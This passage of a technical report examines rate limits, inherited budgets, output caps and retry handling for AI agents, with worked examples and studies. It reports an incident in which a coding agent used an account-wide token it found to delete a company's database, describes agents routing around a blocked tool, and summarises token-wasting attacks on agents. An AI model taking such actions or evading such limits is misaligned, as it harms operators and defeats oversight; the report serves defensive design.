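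Even without an attacker, an agent can also multiply its allowance by starting sub-agents. GitHub gives the example of an agent that starts three others, each of which starts three more. After four rounds there are 121 agents. If each had its own quota of 2,000 emails a day, they could send 242,000 a day.

GitHub's default allows each run to assign work to only one other agent, which prevents exponential growth. But each agent can still start another, so the chain can continue indefinitely. A limit on how many sub-agents each agent may start therefore needs a second limit, on either the length of the chain or the total work.

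### Budgets that sub-agents inherit

The usual solution is to split the parent's budget, as in the example of five sub-agents and one dollar. Let B be the parent's budget, c the amount it uses itself, and b₁ to bₙ the budgets it gives to its n sub-agents. The host enforces

c + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if no sub-agent exceeds its own budget, the whole group stays within the first agent's budget, however many agents there are. This holds even when sub-agents start others. The paper's software checks the planned budgets before the first model call.

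Under this rule, an agent gains nothing by starting sub-agents. In *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, a sub-agent's budget is a loan from its parent. The software refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget and returns the loan to the parent when the sub-agent retires.

Small mistakes can break the rule that a sub-agent's allowance comes out of its parent's. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, follows this rule, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tool calls left could give a sub-agent −50 and end up with 150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

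A weaker rule requires only that each sub-agent's limits be no higher than its parent's. Muruaga (2026) proves in *Bounded Agents* that the possible damage can't grow from one agent to the next in a chain if each sub-agent also inherits the record of what its parent has already used. This limits what an attacker can do by taking over one sub-agent. But the proof covers only a single chain. If a parent has used 40 of its 100 units and starts five sub-agents, each could use the remaining 60 units, for a total of 300, unless they share a counter or split the remainder.

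Lost replies can also cause overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a parent that stops waiting for a sub-agent, assumes it has failed and takes back its budget. Suppose the parent gives that budget of $0.40 to a second sub-agent, and then the first one finishes. Together they have spent $0.80. The parent has to set the original $0.40 aside until it knows whether the first sub-agent spent it, as a ledger should after a model call with an unknown outcome.

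### Limits on new identities and on the total

Inherited budgets work only for sub-agents that the host creates, so they don't stop an agent from opening a new account with an outside service. To prevent that, an operator can restrict who may create identities. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, requires a person to sign the certificate and policy of every new sub-agent and by default limits chains of sub-agents to five levels. It also charges each payment to the parent's budget. Requiring a signature is practical for a few long-lived purchasing agents, but it would be tedious for the person signing if a coding agent started dozens of sub-agents an hour.

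A public service can't ask its owner to approve every customer. It can make accounts harder to obtain, although the scripts in Google's May report were designed to pass such checks. It can also count requests by target. If a login page allows ten failed attempts an hour for each account, an attacker gets no extra attempts by rotating addresses. Similarly, the cap of three emails a day to each customer holds however many agents are sending. But an attacker can deliberately use up the ten attempts to lock out the account's owner.

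An aggregate cap covers everyone together, whatever identities they use. Mohammadi's simulation shows why a company might need one even without an attacker. Fifty agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of possible losses over a trading day. When supply prices rose suddenly, many of the agents bought at once. Every order was within its own limits, but the total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A shared budget kept the total within the company's limit in every run.

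The individual limits were enough with ten agents, but with a thousand, the total reached 48 times the company's limit. This is mostly arithmetic, because the simulation kept the company's limit fixed while the number of agents grew twentyfold from 50. Operators could still easily make this mistake if they copy an agent and its limits without reconsidering the total.

The shared budget also blocked most of the extra purchases, allowing only 14% of the requests in the sudden burst. Some of the blocked purchases may have been worthwhile. An aggregate cap doesn't account for which agent has the best reason to buy, so a company that uses one should reserve some allowance for its most important agents.

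### Where the counter sits

A rate limit offers no protection if the agent can change its own count, whether by editing the file that stores it or by restarting the program that keeps it. A gateway avoids this by running as a separate program. *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification from Microsoft, puts rate limiting in the gateway.

The counter also has to cover every route to the action it limits. Suppose the gateway limits the support agent's email tool, but the agent can also run commands on a computer that has its own mail program. If the email tool stops working, a capable model may use that program to complete its task, even without malicious intent. The operator has to remove the second route or make it pass through the same counter.

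The count has to happen at each tool call, because a counter placed elsewhere can miss most of the activity. Arcjet points out that a limit on incoming web requests counts how often users start an agent, while one start can lead to 50 tool calls. The tianpan.co post describes a similar gap in limits on model calls, since the host may run every tool call in a response before the gateway next checks the budget.

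The Model Context Protocol's rate-limit rule for tool servers, worded as in Model Context Protocol (2025), lets each server's developer decide what to count and against whose allowance. A server can count only the calls it receives, so an agent with access to three email servers has three separate allowances. A limit on the agent's total across all three has to be set in the host or in a gateway in front of the servers.

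The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the shopping basket in the specification's example, returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. Counting calls per basket would be a mistake, because the model can ask for a new basket whenever it reaches the limit. Where callers have to log in, the specification recommends checking on every call whether they may use the basket, and it is much better to count calls against the identity from that login.

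### Output caps in GitHub's Agentic Workflows

GitHub keeps both the counter and write permission out of the agent's control. The agent can read the project but can't change it. To post a comment, it adds a request to a list. A separate job with write permission reads the list, checks it against the limits and carries out the permitted requests. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires this separation so that even if a hostile instruction takes over the agent, the agent doesn't have the login details needed to post directly.

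The default caps differ by type of action:

| Action | Default maximum per run |
|---|---|
| Create an issue | 1 |
| Post a comment | 1 |
| Merge a code change | 1 |
| Assign work to a coding agent | 1 |
| Start another workflow | 3 |
| Add labels | 5 calls |
| Close proposed code changes without merging them | 10 |
| Create security alerts about the code | Unlimited |

These are simple counts, but a separate cap for each action avoids some of the problems with weights. An agent that posts no comments can't use the spare allowance to merge more code. Operators can change many of the defaults and should set the important ones explicitly, since GitHub's page on rate limiting lists the default for starting other workflows as 1, not 3.

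An attacker could try to change the cap, for example from 1 to −1, which means unlimited. GitHub computes a fingerprint of the settings when it prepares the workflow and checks it before the run. The check doesn't help if the attacker can change the original settings in the project, so GitHub also recommends requiring a second person to review such changes.

The arrangement suits work that can wait. A coding agent loses little if its comment appears a few minutes later, and the writing job has the full list of requests before carrying out any. A support agent could also work this way by submitting all its emails for a case at the end. The arrangement would be harder to use for an agent that must see the result of one action before choosing the next.

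The caps apply to each run, so an agent that runs a hundred times can create a hundred issues. With a limit of five runs an hour for each user, someone with twenty accounts could trigger all hundred in an hour if the runs were short enough. GitHub slows this by running one agent job at a time for each AI engine, and a daily limit on AI credits can stop further runs from starting. But that limit counts the credits used for the model's work, and an agent can create an unwanted issue using very few.

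## Setting the numbers: how much harm a limit still allows

Before choosing the numbers, an operator needs to know how much harm an agent could do under a given pair of limits. Let h be the most harm that one action can cause, q the unused part of the quota, and T the time until someone stops the agent. In that time the spike limit admits at most b + rT actions, where b is the burst size and r the refill rate, and the quota admits at most q. An action has to pass both limits, so the lower number applies:

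harm ≤ h × min(q, b + rT)

For the support agent, b is 20, r is 10 a minute, and q is 2,000 at the start of the day. The table assumes that a loop starts just after midnight and that each surplus email costs 10 cents, as before.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Emails with no limits | With the spike limit alone | With both limits | Most harm with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 120 | 120 | $12 |
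| 30 minutes | 9,000 | 320 | 320 | $32 |
| 198 minutes | 59,400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $200 |
| 8 hours | 144,000 | 4,820 | 2,000 | $200 |
| 24 hours | 432,000 | 14,420 | 2,000 | $200 |

The limits reduce the damage done in half an hour from $900 to $32. If nobody notices for a day, the spike limit alone would allow about 14,400 emails, but the quota stops the agent at 2,000.

The quota becomes the tighter limit after 198 minutes, when 20 + 10T reaches 2,000. A company that usually catches loops within half an hour would gain nothing by cutting the quota to 1,000. Halving the refill rate would reduce the half-hour worst case from 320 emails to 170. If the loop starts after an ordinary day's 960 emails, only 1,040 remain, and the quota becomes the tighter limit after 102 minutes.

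When an agent has several tools, the operator can calculate the most harm each tool's limit allows and add up the results. For the support agent, 100 refunds of $50 could cost $5,000 a day, compared with $200 for emails, so the operator's time would be better spent on the refund limit than on fine-tuning the email quota.

### What the bound assumes

The bound is reliable only if h is, so each action needs its own ceiling. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes letting agents that deal with customers carry out actions up to a set value by themselves and sending anything above that to a human approver. The ceiling should be lower for an agent that executes actions directly than for one that drafts them for a person to confirm. The operator still needs a cap on the total, since an agent can split a large sum into small ones.

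Using the average harm for h is also wrong if later actions do more damage than earlier ones. A customer may ignore the first duplicate parcel email but leave after the three-hundredth.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had a runaway program of this kind in 2012. According to the SEC, the US financial regulator, the firm deployed new code incorrectly, and its order router no longer registered when an order had been filled. In 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $115 per order sent. A cap of 100 market orders per customer order would have stopped the router at 21,200 orders, which would have lost about $2.4 million at that average. The loss under this cap could have been quite different, because the loss on each order depended on market prices and on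 the several billion dollars of unwanted positions Knight was building up.

An operator who has to guess h should guess high. Mohammadi varied the estimated loss per purchase in the simulation of purchasing agents. When the estimates were half the correct value, real losses exceeded the company's tolerance in 32% of runs, and the ledger showed no problem. When they were four times the correct value, the agents completed only 5% of their proposed purchases by value, but staff would soon complain about that. Even a correct estimate can become too low in a crisis. When the event that triggered the buying also cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs.

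T has to include the time it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and apply the stop. Automatic stops shorten T, but a stop that waits for losses to appear will still be late. Mohammadi tested one that halted every agent once the observed loss reached the tolerated $250,000. Final losses were 1.03 times that amount when losses were observed instantly, and 2.2 times when observation lagged by the full length of the buying burst.

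If the loop runs past midnight, the operator has to add the next day's quota to q. The bound also assumes that every route to the action passes through a working counter, but some limits are written down and never enforced. In *Bounded Loops*, a study of controls for agents, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found six such limits in their own work, including one among the assumptions of a proof.

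### When one action is too many

Any limit above zero allows at least one action, so it doesn't usefully bound the harm if a single action, such as deleting the production database, can ruin the company.

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of events from Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token for the whole account on the user's machine and used it to send one deletion request. Railway's software carried out the request immediately, as it would have for an ordinary script.

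Early reports said the agent had also deleted the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. PocketOS was lucky that its host kept separate copies for disasters.

The usual reply is to set the limit at zero unless a person approves the action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes one way to do this for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A gateway holds the request so a person can review who made it, the reason, the exact inputs and a preview of the changes. The approval expires, and it contains a fingerprint of the tool and its inputs, so an agent with approval to delete a test database can't use that approval to delete the production one.

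The design requires approval for deletions in development and staging, and forbids agents from deleting anything in production. When the company can't tolerate an action even once, taking the tool away is safer than relying on review, because reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer catches 99 of every 100 mistaken deletions, the remaining one still does its full damage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model of agents' expected harm to reach the same conclusion, that neither review nor the ability to reverse actions can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible.

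Someone also has to decide which actions need approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) calls for a person to approve high-impact actions. According to CyberScoop, it says the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The PocketOS case supports this advice, since the agent had decided by itself that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

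However, a zero limit in PocketOS's own gateway would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent went directly to Railway. PocketOS would have needed a token without permission to delete, or Railway would have had to enforce the limit.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through its API can now be undone for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already could. An undo period makes h much lower by turning a permanent loss into an interruption, but only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a database at 18:00 on a Friday, the period ends on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to the office.

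### Choosing limits from normal use

For actions that an agent needs to repeat, the operator can start with a high quantile of past use during ordinary work, add a margin, and test the resulting quota on work that wasn't used to set it. Suppose the support agent sent at most 1,600 emails on 95 of the last 100 working days. A quota of 1,600 would interrupt it on about one day in 20. Adding a 25% margin gives the quota of 2,000.

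The quantity measured matters as much as the percentile. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so a limit at the 99th percentile of all minutes would block some emails in about five minutes of every day. It's better to record the busiest minute of each day and take a high percentile of those peaks. Microsoft similarly advises websites to find each client's highest count in any five minutes and set the limit near the 95th percentile of these peaks. In its demonstration, the busiest address reached 459 requests and the next 106, while most stayed below 30. A limit based on the single highest peak would have been far too loose for nearly every address.

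Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* automates this for each type of request. It divides the last seven days of traffic into ten-minute periods for each session and recommends a limit. Cloudflare advises customers to use its overall recommendation rather than any single percentile, because outliers could cause the limit to block legitimate users. When there is little data, it suggests logging violations before blocking anything. For a support agent, an operator could log violations of the new limit for a few weeks and read the emails it would have blocked.

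Seven days of records can miss a month-end billing run, and a loop that nobody noticed will raise the percentile. In another guide, Cloudflare recommends using a period outside peak traffic to find the regular rate. That helps keep attacks out of the record, but it also leaves out busy days, such as the day after a storm, when customers most need their parcel notices.

The limit has to fit both the agent's past use and the loss the company will accept. If the company will accept a $50 loss in a half-hour loop, at 10 cents an email it can allow 500 emails. With a burst of 20, the refill rate can be as high as 16 a minute, well above the present ten. If the company will accept only $10, the refill rate has to fall below 2.7 a minute, only slightly above the agent's normal pace of two. The company would then have to detect loops faster, make each email less harmful or accept more interruptions.

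### Tight limits and interrupted work

Token budgets are harder to calibrate than email limits, because token use can vary widely between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents with eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

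Token use was also hard to predict. Experts had estimated how long each problem would take a human programmer, but 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use (1 would be perfect) and were systematically too low. If an operator let the agent propose its own budget, that budget would therefore interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

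Capping the expensive runs that Bai and colleagues studied would probably have cut waste, but it would also have lost some correct solutions. Models often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly in these runs, and they generally spent more on problems that none of them could solve. But when the researchers compared runs of the same problem, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, so the most expensive runs succeeded about as often as cheaper ones.

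In Mohammadi's simulation, a shared budget equal to the company's $250,000 loss tolerance admitted all routine purchases before a sudden burst of buying, and half that budget still admitted 93%. A budget of twice the tolerance admitted more of the burst, but losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. A tight budget held up routine purchases more after the burst, because the burst had used up the budget and they had to wait for the next period. When Mohammadi added an authority that could approve 50 more actions per period, admission of these later purchases recovered to 93%, but recorded exposure rose by $75,000. The cap on approvals is sensible because an approver who could allow any number of requests would make the budget ineffective.

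Slowing the agent before stopping it can also reduce interruptions. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends gradual throttling for sustained heavy use and hard cutoffs for single runaway sessions. Suppose the gateway halves the support agent's refill rate once it has sent 1,000 emails. A loop would then take 298 minutes to use up the quota instead of 198, giving staff another 100 minutes to notice. On a busy but normal day, the agent would keep the same total quota, but customers would receive later emails more slowly.

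### Bounded Autonomy: calibrated budgets under attack

*Bounded Autonomy*, from November 2026, tests how effective calibrated budgets are when someone is trying to waste an agent's tokens. Its host divides each task into a fixed plan of subtasks that the agent can't change. In a customer-service task, for example, the agent might have to find an order before changing it. The host checks the business records to confirm that a subtask is complete before it unlocks the next, so the agent's claim or a misleading tool result isn't enough to mark the work finished.

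Each subtask receives one token budget, and retrying it, renaming it or restarting the agent doesn't provide another. To set the budgets, the researchers first ran the agents on training tasks without attacks and calculated the smallest starting budget that would have let each subtask finish. This can be more than the tokens used, because before each call the gateway reserves the most tokens that call could use. For example, a subtask that makes two calls, each reserving 20,000 tokens but using only 5,000, needs a budget of 25,000 because it must have 20,000 left after the first call to start the second.

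For each task, the researchers took the most demanding subtask, and then the 95th percentile across tasks. They split the training tasks into five groups, repeated the calculation on four groups at a time, and measured how far the tasks in the fifth exceeded the result. From these differences they calculated an adjustment meant to cover about 95% of tasks. The final budget is

budget = 1.02 × max(calibrated demand, reservation for the first call)

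The factor of 1.02 adds a 2% margin. The researchers took their tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in telecoms, retail, banking and air travel, plus a small practice domain. They used 354 tasks for training, 88 for choosing settings and 127 for the final test, and kept related tasks in the same set. At these settings, the adjustment needs at least 19 training tasks. The practice domain had only three training tasks, so its budgets can't have come from the published formula, but it also supplied only three of the test tasks.

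An agent that runs out of tokens can draw on a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the token cap for the whole task. All subtasks share the pool, and nothing can refill it. If interruptions came with fresh tokens, an attacker could cause them deliberately to get more. The host allows at most three recovery attempts, and before each one it checks which actions took place so that the agent doesn't repeat a completed refund.

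Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that steps have to share a single repair allowance. If each step has its own, two steps can keep sending work back to each other forever. With a shared allowance of R repairs, a run can take at most R + 1 times as many attempts as it could without repairs. Five steps with up to three attempts each can take 15 attempts without repairs, or 60 if the system allows three repairs.

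The comparison agent in *Bounded Autonomy*, called DAG-Agent, had the same plan, models, tools, step limit and deadline, but no budgets, independent checks or recovery pool. The table shows the results with the model Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack.

| Condition | Tokens per task, DAG-Agent | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Change | Success with Bounded Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
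| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | +0.2% | 76%, the same as DAG-Agent |
| Up to four 128 KiB texts added to the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | 43%, against 57% |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of repeated text | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | 48%, against 43% |

Without an attack, the budgets did not reduce overall success. Changes by domain ranged from a ten-point gain in air travel to a five-point drop in retail. Air travel had only 20 test tasks, so its gain amounts to two tasks.

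The budgets could save the most tokens when tool results were oversized. They had little effect on the error attack, partly because that attack wasted few tokens. It sent at most four short messages before letting the tool work again, which raised DAG-Agent's token use by only 22%. In the support agent's loop, the tool never works, so the 5.1% saving on the error attack is a poor guide to what a budget would save in that loop.

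Under the strongest context attack, the budgets saved 22.5% of the tokens but lost about a quarter of the successful tasks. Dividing tokens by the success rate gives about 495,000 tokens per successful task with the budgets and 482,000 without them. The budgets therefore did not make completed work cheaper in this case, although they still capped the total bill. Some tasks may have failed because the attack could strike four times, while the host allowed only three recoveries.

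Recovery was essential. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, task success was between 55% and 64% with the recovery pool and between 21% and 31% without it. Tasks used less than 40% of the pool on average. Without recovery, a strict budget would have let an attacker stop most of the work by wasting a few tokens, a serious weakness if the attacker aims to disrupt the service.

With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the budgets reduced token use by about 74% under the largest tool result, 14% under the strongest context attack and 8% under the strongest error attack. The success rate was 86% without an attack, compared with 83% for DAG-Agent, but it was lower than DAG-Agent's under the strongest version of each attack. Qwen's gain under false errors may therefore not carry over to other models.

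The experiment didn't include an agent with a plain fixed token cap, so it can't show how much the calibration adds. The method also works only for tasks that someone can plan in advance and check against a database, such as changing a flight booking, which excludes open-ended research.

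## What an agent does when it is refused

When the support agent's bucket is empty, the gateway can return an error for the next email, hold the email back, store it for later, offer an alternative that uses fewer resources, refer the decision to a person or stop the task. The choice determines what information the model gets about the limit, and so what the agent does next.

| Response | What the agent receives | What can still go wrong in a loop |
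|---|---|---|
| Refuse | An error straight away | The agent tries again and uses every new permit, and the model bill keeps growing |
| Delay | The normal result, but late | Emails continue at the refill rate |
| Queue | A notice that the tool has accepted the email | Emails continue after the agent has stopped |
| Offer a cheaper service | A plainer result, which may look normal | The loop continues at a lower cost per step |
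| Suspend until a person approves | A "pending" result, or nothing | Other tools keep working unless the host pauses them too |
| End the task | Nothing, because the host makes no more model calls | Work stays half finished, and the host may restart the task |

A delay works well if the host waits for each call to finish, because the agent can't make a second attempt in the meantime. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* lists deliberate delay, or "tarpitting", among the ways to handle overload. But if the delay is longer than the host's timeout of, say, 60 seconds, and the host tries again, the gateway may be holding two copies of the same email.

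Queues can do harm long after the fault is over. The 8,700 emails that the half-hour loop leaves in an unlimited queue would take another 14.5 hours to go out. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends that servers not work on requests after the caller's deadline has passed. If each queued email expired after ten minutes, at most about 100 more would go out once someone stopped the agent.

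When Google Search is overloaded, it searches a smaller part of its index. A gateway for agents can similarly switch to a cheaper model, as Microsoft's TokenOps does near the end of a budget. This saves money on useful work but can also keep a looping agent running longer. If the new model costs a tenth as much, the remaining budget pays for ten times as many calls, each of which may trigger another action. For the email tool, saving drafts is a safer substitute, because they do no harm until someone sends them.

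Ending the task is the surest way to stop a loop, but if the host stops the support agent between issuing a refund and cancelling the order, the customer may get both the money and the parcel. HiveMind, the scheduling software that Agyemang and colleagues built for groups of coding agents, warns an agent when it has used 85% of its token budget. At 100%, it saves the agent's state to disk and stops the agent.

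### Status 429 and the Retry-After header

The HTTP Working Group's standard defines status code 429, the usual refusal on the web, to mean that the user has sent too many requests in a given amount of time. The response should explain the condition and may include a Retry-After header with the time to wait, which the standard's example sets to 3600 seconds, or one hour. A server can return a 429 without the header and still comply.

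Status 429 is a client error, and most client errors mean that the same request will fail again. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026), a study of how Java programs call language models, explains that repeating a malformed request or one with a bad login is pointless, whereas a 429 means the client should slow down. Requests that fail with a server error, numbered from 500, may also succeed on a second attempt. http.dev's *Retry-After* notes that the header also accompanies status 503, which means that the server is overloaded or down for maintenance.

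In the running example, the gateway first refuses an email four seconds into the loop, and the next permit is due two seconds later, so Retry-After should be 2. But if a loop that starts at 09:00 uses up the quota at 12:18, the next refusal should set Retry-After to about 42,000, the number of seconds until midnight.

If the agent is faulty, a host that obeys the Retry-After header waits until just after midnight and then sends the next duplicate. The header only indicates when capacity will return, so the operator still has to decide whether the agent should resume at all.

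Hosts often have trouble telling a short limit from a long one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the decisions a host's developer has to make, based on Joshi's own host and tests of ten others. An overloaded service, a short rate limit and a spent usage limit can all produce the same status code. The host should wait seconds for the first and about a minute for the second, but for the third it should stop work until the stated reset time. Some software distinguishes them by searching the error text for familiar phrases. In one failure Joshi describes, a message about a weekly limit, with an instruction to try again in two days, matched a phrase for short limits, so the host kept retrying. Joshi's own host treats any wait longer than about a minute as a spent limit.

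*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, gives rate-limit refusals a fixed code, `agent.rate_limited`, which a host can recognise without interpreting the wording. If the server sends no Retry-After header, the client must wait before retrying, and wait longer each time. A separate code for a spent quota would also help, because the client should respond to that refusal differently.

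### How retries multiply

Several programs between the model and the mail service may retry a failed request, often without the others detecting it. In Google's example, a web page, a frontend server and a backend server each make up to four attempts, so one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on an overloaded database. Likewise, if an agent's mail library, tool server and host each try four times, one tool call from the model becomes 64 attempts. If the model also makes the call four times, the total is 256.

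The support agent's email tool makes this worse because it reports an error after each successful send, so every automatic retry sends the same customer another email. Without a volume limit, one decision by the model could send 64 copies before the model received an error message, and a limit on model calls would count all 64 as one call.

Developers can stack retry loops by accident. Spring AI, a Java framework, leaves retries to OpenAI's official library and allows three by default, for a total of four attempts. A developer who wraps this in another loop of four attempts gets up to 16. LangChain4j, another Java framework, has its own retry loop, so switching frameworks can change the number of attempts even if the developer's code stays the same.

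In Joshi's host, the part that sends requests makes three attempts in each of six rounds, or 18 in total. Joshi knew that these two layers of retries overlapped and relied on a cap on rounds and an overall deadline to contain them. In one test the cap ended the attempts after about 260 seconds, while the screen still displayed a message that they would continue for ten minutes. The lesson is to limit the whole episode, from the first failure until a success, instead of each layer separately.

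Retries can also keep an overloaded service from recovering. Google gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients send again a second later along with the next 10,100. The server now rejects 200, then 300, and so on. Even if the original traffic later falls to 9,000, the retries may keep the server overloaded. Google recommends a retry budget for each program, for instance 60 retries a minute, beyond which the program does not retry failed requests.

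Joshi describes hosts that get around a spent limit by switching to the next account with the same provider, or to a backup model, sometimes from another company. This is useful when a provider has an outage in the middle of a customer's case. But if the operator relies on a $100 cap on each of three accounts, a runaway task can spend $300, because the host automatically moves it from one account to the next. A budget attached to the task avoids this because it applies whichever account is charged.

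### Exponential backoff with random delay

The usual remedy for rapid retries is to wait longer after each failure. HiveMind calculates the delay before retry number k as

d_k = min(d_max, d_base · 2^k + U(0, d_base))

Here d_base is the starting delay, d_max is the longest delay allowed, and U(0, d_base) is a random amount between zero and the starting delay. If d_base is one second, d_max is 60 seconds and k starts at zero, the first delay is between one and two seconds, the second between two and three, and the third between four and five. From the seventh retry on, each delay is exactly 60 seconds. If the server has sent a Retry-After header, HiveMind uses its value instead.

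The random part of the delay keeps agents that failed together from retrying together, but in HiveMind's formula it is fairly small. By their sixth retry, ten agents refused at the same moment have waited a little over a minute but are still at most six seconds apart. Choosing each delay at random from anywhere between zero and its maximum would spread them out much more, although some agents would retry very early.

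Backoff greatly reduces the number of attempts but may barely reduce the harm. Suppose the looping support agent's host retries each refused email after one second, then two, then four, and the agent starts the next email as soon as one goes through. Without random variation in the delays, the agent makes about 1,100 attempts in half an hour instead of 9,000, so the gateway has far less work to do. But nearly all of the 320 permitted emails still go out to customers, because unused permits stay in the bucket until the next attempt.

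### HiveMind's shared backpressure

Agents that back off separately may still overwhelm a shared service, because none of them has information about the others. HiveMind instead puts one program between all the agents and the model provider. This program retries failed requests on the agents' behalf and adjusts how many may be open at once. The adjustment follows a rule called additive increase, multiplicative decrease, which long ago helped prevent congestion on the internet. If c is the present cap on open requests, the next one is

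- min(C_max, c + α) if the average response time is within the target
- max(C_min, c × β) if the average is too slow, or as soon as an error such as a 429 arrives

By default, α and β are both 0.5. If the cap starts at ten, the maximum in HiveMind's settings for OpenAI, one refusal cuts it to five and a second cuts it to two and a half. Getting back from five to ten takes ten updates with good response times. Because the cap recovers more slowly than it drops, the agents give the service time to catch up.

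HiveMind handles longer failures with a circuit breaker. Once it has recorded at least 20 requests and half or more have failed, it rejects every request for ten seconds with status 503 and a Retry-After header. It then lets one test request through. If that succeeds, normal service resumes. If it fails, the breaker rejects requests again.

Agyemang and colleagues compared agents with and without HiveMind on a simulated provider. They counted an agent as failed if it stopped before completing its calls.

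| Test | Agents | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 requests a minute | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 requests a minute | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 requests a minute | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 requests a minute | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| 60 a minute, with 13% random errors | 11 | 73% | 18% |
| 20 a minute, with 15% random errors | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| 60 a minute, with sudden slowdowns | 10 | 100% | 0% |

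These improvements are large, but agents that give up at the first serious error are a weak baseline. Agyemang and colleagues also switched off HiveMind's parts one at a time in the test with 11 agents. Without retries, seven agents failed. Without the adjustable cap and circuit breaker, one failed. None failed with the complete system, but two had failed in the main test under the same conditions, so a difference of one agent could easily be chance. The experiment provides good evidence for retrying centrally but little evidence about the additive-increase rule.

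Tests with real models on a local machine had no failures with or without HiveMind, so they showed only that it added less than three milliseconds per request.

HiveMind hides refusals from the agent, which is awkward for containment. Calls simply take longer, so nothing prompts the model to reconsider. HiveMind also adjusts its cap according to the health of the service, regardless of the value of the work. If a runaway agent is the only one using an idle provider, the cap rises to its maximum, and only the token budget would then stop the agent.

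### How the wording of a refusal changes behaviour

If the refusal does reach the model, it usually arrives as a short text in the tool result. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested how much that text matters. They first collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular Model Context Protocol servers. Of these, 949 included an instruction for the caller, and about half of the instructions depended on something the server couldn't detect, such as whether the caller had a terminal. Thirty of the instructions concerned rate limits. Twenty of those were to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat.

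Xu and Wu then built 168 test scenarios from an existing tool-use benchmark, 24 of them about rate limits. In each scenario, they replayed a task up to a certain tool call, made that call fail with one of six error texts, and let the agent continue until it ended its turn or had made eight tool calls. A program checked whether the task ended in the correct state. Five OpenAI models ran each scenario three times with each text, so each row in the table covers 360 runs.

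| Text after a rate-limit refusal | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |
| The cause and an instruction to call the wrong tool | 66% |
| The cause and a step the agent had no means to carry out | 8% |

When the refusal read "Wait before retrying.", wording taken from GitHub's tool server, agents recovered between 1% and 11% of tasks, depending on the model. Naming the call raised this to between 78% and 99%. It also added about one tool call per task and raised average token use from 3,098 to 5,409.

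A bare failure notice worked far better than an accurate explanation. Many agents that received no explanation retried the same call, which was the correct fix in this experiment. Agents told that they had reached a limit usually ended the turn. Even the wrong instruction, which was to make a different call, helped because many agents then retried the failed call as well.

An operator with a healthy agent benefits from writing more specific refusal messages. The support agent may hit its spike limit while notifying customers about a broken-down van, and a vague refusal could leave some of them uninformed. A message that names the email tool and the wait time would probably let the agent finish the job.

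An operator would want the opposite result from a runaway agent, such as one that is sending duplicates. "Wait before retrying." ended 94% of the runs without a repair, which would suit that operator, while the instruction to call again would encourage the agent to continue. If an agent had an 88% chance of continuing after each refusal, independent of earlier refusals, it would continue about seven times on average before it stopped. Xu and Wu tested only one planned refusal per task, and their agents were doing legitimate work, so nobody knows whether these rates hold in a real loop.

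The agents also had no clock or terminal and could only call the task's tools. A coding agent that can run a command to pause for ten seconds might easily follow "Wait before retrying." The experiment also didn't enforce a wait, so an immediate second call always succeeded. A real gateway would refuse that call if the next permit were still six seconds away. In practice, the 88% would depend on whether the host pauses.

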